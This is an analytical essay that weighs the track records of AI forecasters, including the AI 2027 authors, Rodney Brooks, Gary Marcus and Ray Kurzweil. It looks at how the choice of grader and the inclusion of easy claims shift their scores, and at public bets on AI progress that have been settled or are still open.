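One disputed grade concerns the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a corrected version of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer grade, because the graph was the forecast that readers saw. Another disputed grade concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. After a trial found that early-2025 tools had slowed programmers down, the authors lowered their estimate for the start of 2025. Their estimate for the end of the year was then about the same as their original estimate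 for the start. According to a later comment on the blog of the AI Futures Project (2026), the group behind the scenario, this "arguably" made the grade too harsh.

In the scenario, by the end of 2026 AI speeds up AI software research 1.9-fold, and a leading company has annualized revenue of $55 billion and a value of $2.5 trillion. In the related model, AI can by then complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80% reliability. Revenue has already passed the predicted level. The coding forecast looks far too early, because the record on METR's test was just over three hours in May. It would have to rise about fortyfold by the end of December.

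Lifland and Kokotajlo moved their dates later during 2025. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they put the jump between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By the time they made this estimate, Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

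Some evidence about the team comes from outside its own grading. The AI Futures Project reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey on 2025. These are good results, though the list leaves out any staff who kept their names private, and Lifland decided how the questions resolved. Kokotajlo also wrote a scenario in 2021 called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, says a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 scenario for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the next four years.

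### Brooks's list of 2018

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave each date as "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime", which means not before 2050.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) has 53 dates in its tables. Of these, 42 are for predictions that something will not happen before a certain year or in Brooks's lifetime. By mid-2026 he had graded 34 of the 53, including seven that he graded before their deadlines. One of the seven was his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 big American cities before 2028. Grading it early was reasonable, because Waymo planned to reach ten cities in 2026 and would have had to expand fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

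*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) concludes that Brooks's predictions "held up pretty well" but were a little too optimistic, though it gives no percentage. He had expected regular suborbital tourist flights by 2026 and, by 2025, a talking assistant that remembered earlier conversations well. He was much more accurate than the car and technology executives whose promises he collected in 2017. Of their 20 promises about self-driving cars, 18 were due by the end of 2025, and by his account none had come true. However, Brooks chose those promises himself and had reason to pick bold ones.

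The most serious dispute over Brooks's grades concerns his prediction that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He put the prediction in a new category, "hemming and hawing", because remote staff can tell a stuck car what to do and because Waymo sometimes chooses a different place to stop. His complaint about the stops is fair, but the remote staff don't drive the cars, and on an ordinary reading the prediction failed.

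Brooks also predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, from ideas that researchers had already published. He says large language models fulfilled this prediction, because they became widely known in 2023 and the key paper dates from 2017. The timing was impressive, though he admits he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the new thing would be. But language models are a form of deep learning, so they don't fit the prediction as he wrote it.

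### Marcus's yearly predictions

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven predictions for the year. He predicted, among other things, that there would be no massive advance in AI, no robust solution to hallucinations (confident false statements) and only modest lasting adoption by companies. In *Review of past predictions*, Marcus called all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for OpenAI's o3 model. A critic who regraded the list at Marcus's request gave it 3¼ out of 7.

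They disagreed most about whether 2024 brought a massive advance. The critic said it did, because OpenAI developed o1 and o3, models that work through a problem at length before answering. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as the measure, and it had not appeared. He deserves credit for that, since in January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving by the end of the year at 76%. But models like o1 soon led to large gains in mathematics, so his broader claim that 2024 brought no massive advance has held up poorly. The critic also thought companies were adopting AI faster than almost any earlier technology, while Marcus said that trials did not count as adoption. They could not settle this because "modest" had not been defined with a number.

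Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence. By his own count in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, 16 of the 17 "high confidence" predictions were correct, or 94%, the same score Kurzweil first gave himself. At least nine of the 17 were predictions that an existing situation would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, light regulation or hallucinations. Three were nearly the same claim, since unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors tend to occur together.

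Marcus also admits that some of his forecasts were wrong. He doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round of funding, but it raised one at a valuation of more than $150 billion. Some of his forecasts for 2026 allow for either outcome. For example, he wrote that 2025 would "be known as" the year the bubble peaked, but added that valuations might rise before they fell.

### How the grader and the easy claims change the result

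| Claims | Grader | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% correct or nearly so |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% correct or nearly so |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil for 2009 | Second volunteer group | Same list | 30% true or weakly true |
| Kurzweil for 2019 | 34 volunteers | 105 | About 24% true or weakly true |
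| *AI 2027* for 2025 | Its authors | 15 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
| Brooks's 2018 list | Brooks | About 34 of 53 | "Pretty well", no percentage |
| Marcus for 2024 | Marcus | 7 | All about right |
| Marcus for 2024 | A critic | 7 | 3¼ out of 7 |
| Marcus for 2025, high confidence | Marcus | 17 | 94% correct |

Kurzweil's score fell by more than half under a different grader, and so did Marcus's score for 2024. Some self-graders are less generous. The State of AI Report, for example, rated only 48% of its own predictions as full hits. Graders from the same profession may also share a forecaster's standards. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, by another futurist, calls Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound" and reports that a similar review rated 88% of the writer's own forecasts correct or essentially correct.

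An analysis by davegoldblatt (2026) used Claude and ChatGPT to check 2,218 claims from Marcus's blog and found him right more often than wrong, especially in his specific technical criticisms. But a correct criticism of an existing model is not a forecast, so this result is only weak evidence that he can predict what the next one will do.

Easy claims can greatly raise a forecaster's score. If a forecaster who got four of ten hard predictions right also made ten safe claims that known problems would persist, and all ten held, the score would rise from 40% to 70% with no gain in foresight. Splitting a forecast can have the same effect. Kurzweil predicted that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel in 2009, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, one volunteer reported marking the first part false and the second true,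 so a failed forecast counted as half right. Splitting can also lower a score if several claims depend on one that turns out to be false.

*AI 2027* faced a similar choice in grading its own predictions. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting all 15 equally gave an average of 75% of the predicted pace, or a median of 84%. Averaging by category gave 58–66%. *AI 2027* published both results but preferred the second method, despite the lower score, because it treated computing power as less important than what AI could do.

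### Which methods went with accuracy

Dan Luu studied futurists in 2022 to find out why some forecasters do better than others. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded the predictions that were old enough to check. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, Kurzweil 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, while several others had made predictions too vague or too far ahead to score. Kurzweil's score is so low partly because Luu used a different list of predictions, from a Wikipedia page that an admirer had cited as proof of 86% accuracy.

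The inaccurate futurists tended to apply a few big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and they rarely examined their past errors. For example, Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that the annual gain would exceed a year within ten years. The actual annual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years. By 2016 he had postponed the date by 18 years, to 2029.

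For contrast, Luu added people remembered for good predictions. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored 50%, and Microsoft's early leaders accurately predicted which technologies would matter, though they were too vague about timing to be scored. These forecasters knew their fields in detail and learned from their mistakes. Luu warns that choosing them from memory could bias the comparison. This is a serious weakness, because Luu already knew they had done well.

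The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100% another way, by looking for rash predictions and betting against them, mostly on very conservative terms. This takes judgment, but it works only as long as the rash predictions keep failing.

### Bets with a result

In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his economics midterms, Caplan bet Matthew Barnett $500 at even odds that no AI would get A's on five of six such exams before the end of January 2029. GPT-4 got an A that March, and Caplan acknowledged that he would probably lose, which would end his perfect record. Today's models can prove famous theorems, so he is almost certain to lose.

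The optimist also won Alexander's bet on image generation, though later than Alexander first claimed. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that within three years an AI system could draw complicated scenes correctly. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. The system had ten tries at each of five scenes and had to get every detail right in at least three of the scenes. After three months, Alexander announced that he had won, using Google's Imagen. Readers objected to his grading, partly because he had replaced the people with robots to suit Imagen's restrictions, and he withdrew the claim. OpenAI's GPT-4o met the terms in 2025, shortly before the deadline.

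In 1997 the programmer Darren Cook bet John Tromp, a computer scientist and amateur Go player, $1,000 that a program would beat Tromp at Go by the end of 2010. Cook, the optimist, lost when Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in December 2010. Another program, Zen, beat Tromp 3–1 in January 2012. Like the optimists who bet against David Levy at chess, Cook was right that a program would win but set the deadline too early.

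Barnett has bet on both sides. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which challenged people who expected human-level AI soon. According to Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, they would win if AI completed at most one of a list of tasks by the end of 2025. The list included a very high score on the MATH test, a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, and a robot that could reliably wash and put away dishes. AI managed the first two in time, so on an ordinary reading Barnett and Besiroglu lost. The result is open to some dispute because the Olympiad task named a particular challenge with stricter rules.

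### Bets still open

The odds of a bet show how confident each side is. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed on ten tasks, some of which only exceptional people can do. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000. Brundage can expect to come out ahead only if AI's chance of success is above 91%, so a loss would count heavily against his judgment.

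The optimists in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) took a much smaller risk. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others put up $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The optimists win if US output per person grows by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. They need only a 20% chance of winning to break even on average, so they may well expect to lose.

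Remmelt, a skeptic, is about to lose a bet with Marcus (not Gary Marcus) that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets the stakes at $5,000 against $25,000. To win, Remmelt needs at least two of three things to happen, one of which is for OpenAI's revenue to be below $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualized revenue was more than ten times that. AI shares fell sharply in late 2026, but this doesn't help Remmelt because the terms depend on revenue.

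Gary Marcus has repeatedly failed to get Elon Musk to bet. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) made one public offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024 Musk guessed, wrongly, that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and he reports in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. In August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) says in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk ignored another million-dollar offer. Musk's silence is weak evidence that he doubts his predictions, because a million dollars means little to him.

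### Skill or a fixed lean

A forecaster who always predicts the same pace of progress, whether slow or fast, will look skilled in a decade that happens to match. The best evidence of skill is a correct forecast that goes against the forecaster's usual lean.

Caplan's record shows that a run of successes can be misleading. He won all his bets against rash predictions until he bet against language models in 2023. Marcus's one-year forecasts have a similar weakness, because in many of them he predicted no change. His prediction about GPT-5 was better evidence of skill, because informed people expected the opposite.

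Kurzweil has the longest record, but his dates are usually too early. His date for human-level AI, 2029, has not changed and would have seemed far too soon to most experts in 1999. If human-level AI arrives around 2029, he will have been right about the most important date despite a poor record on the rest. That one success couldn't show whether his method was sound, since the same method failed badly on lifespans.

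Brooks (2020) wrote in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* that his dates "were meant to slow down those expectations". Leaning toward later dates helped his accuracy on household robots, flying cars and electric cars, but not on Waymo. The main exception to this lean is his forecast of a new breakthrough by 2027. Even if his 34 or so grades were independent, a score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. Many are not independent, because several concern the same few companies.

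The *AI 2027* team has the best evidence of skill, because hundreds of other people answered the same questions, but that evidence covers only one year. The team made errors in both directions, though Vollmer, Larsen and Kokotajlo did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress than occurred.

None of these records is long and varied enough to separate skill from a bias that happened to suit the period. Brooks may come closest if he keeps his promise to continue until 2050, but few of his original dates are still ahead. His five newer predictions all run to the end of 2035, and one is that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic", a judgment another grader could easily dispute.
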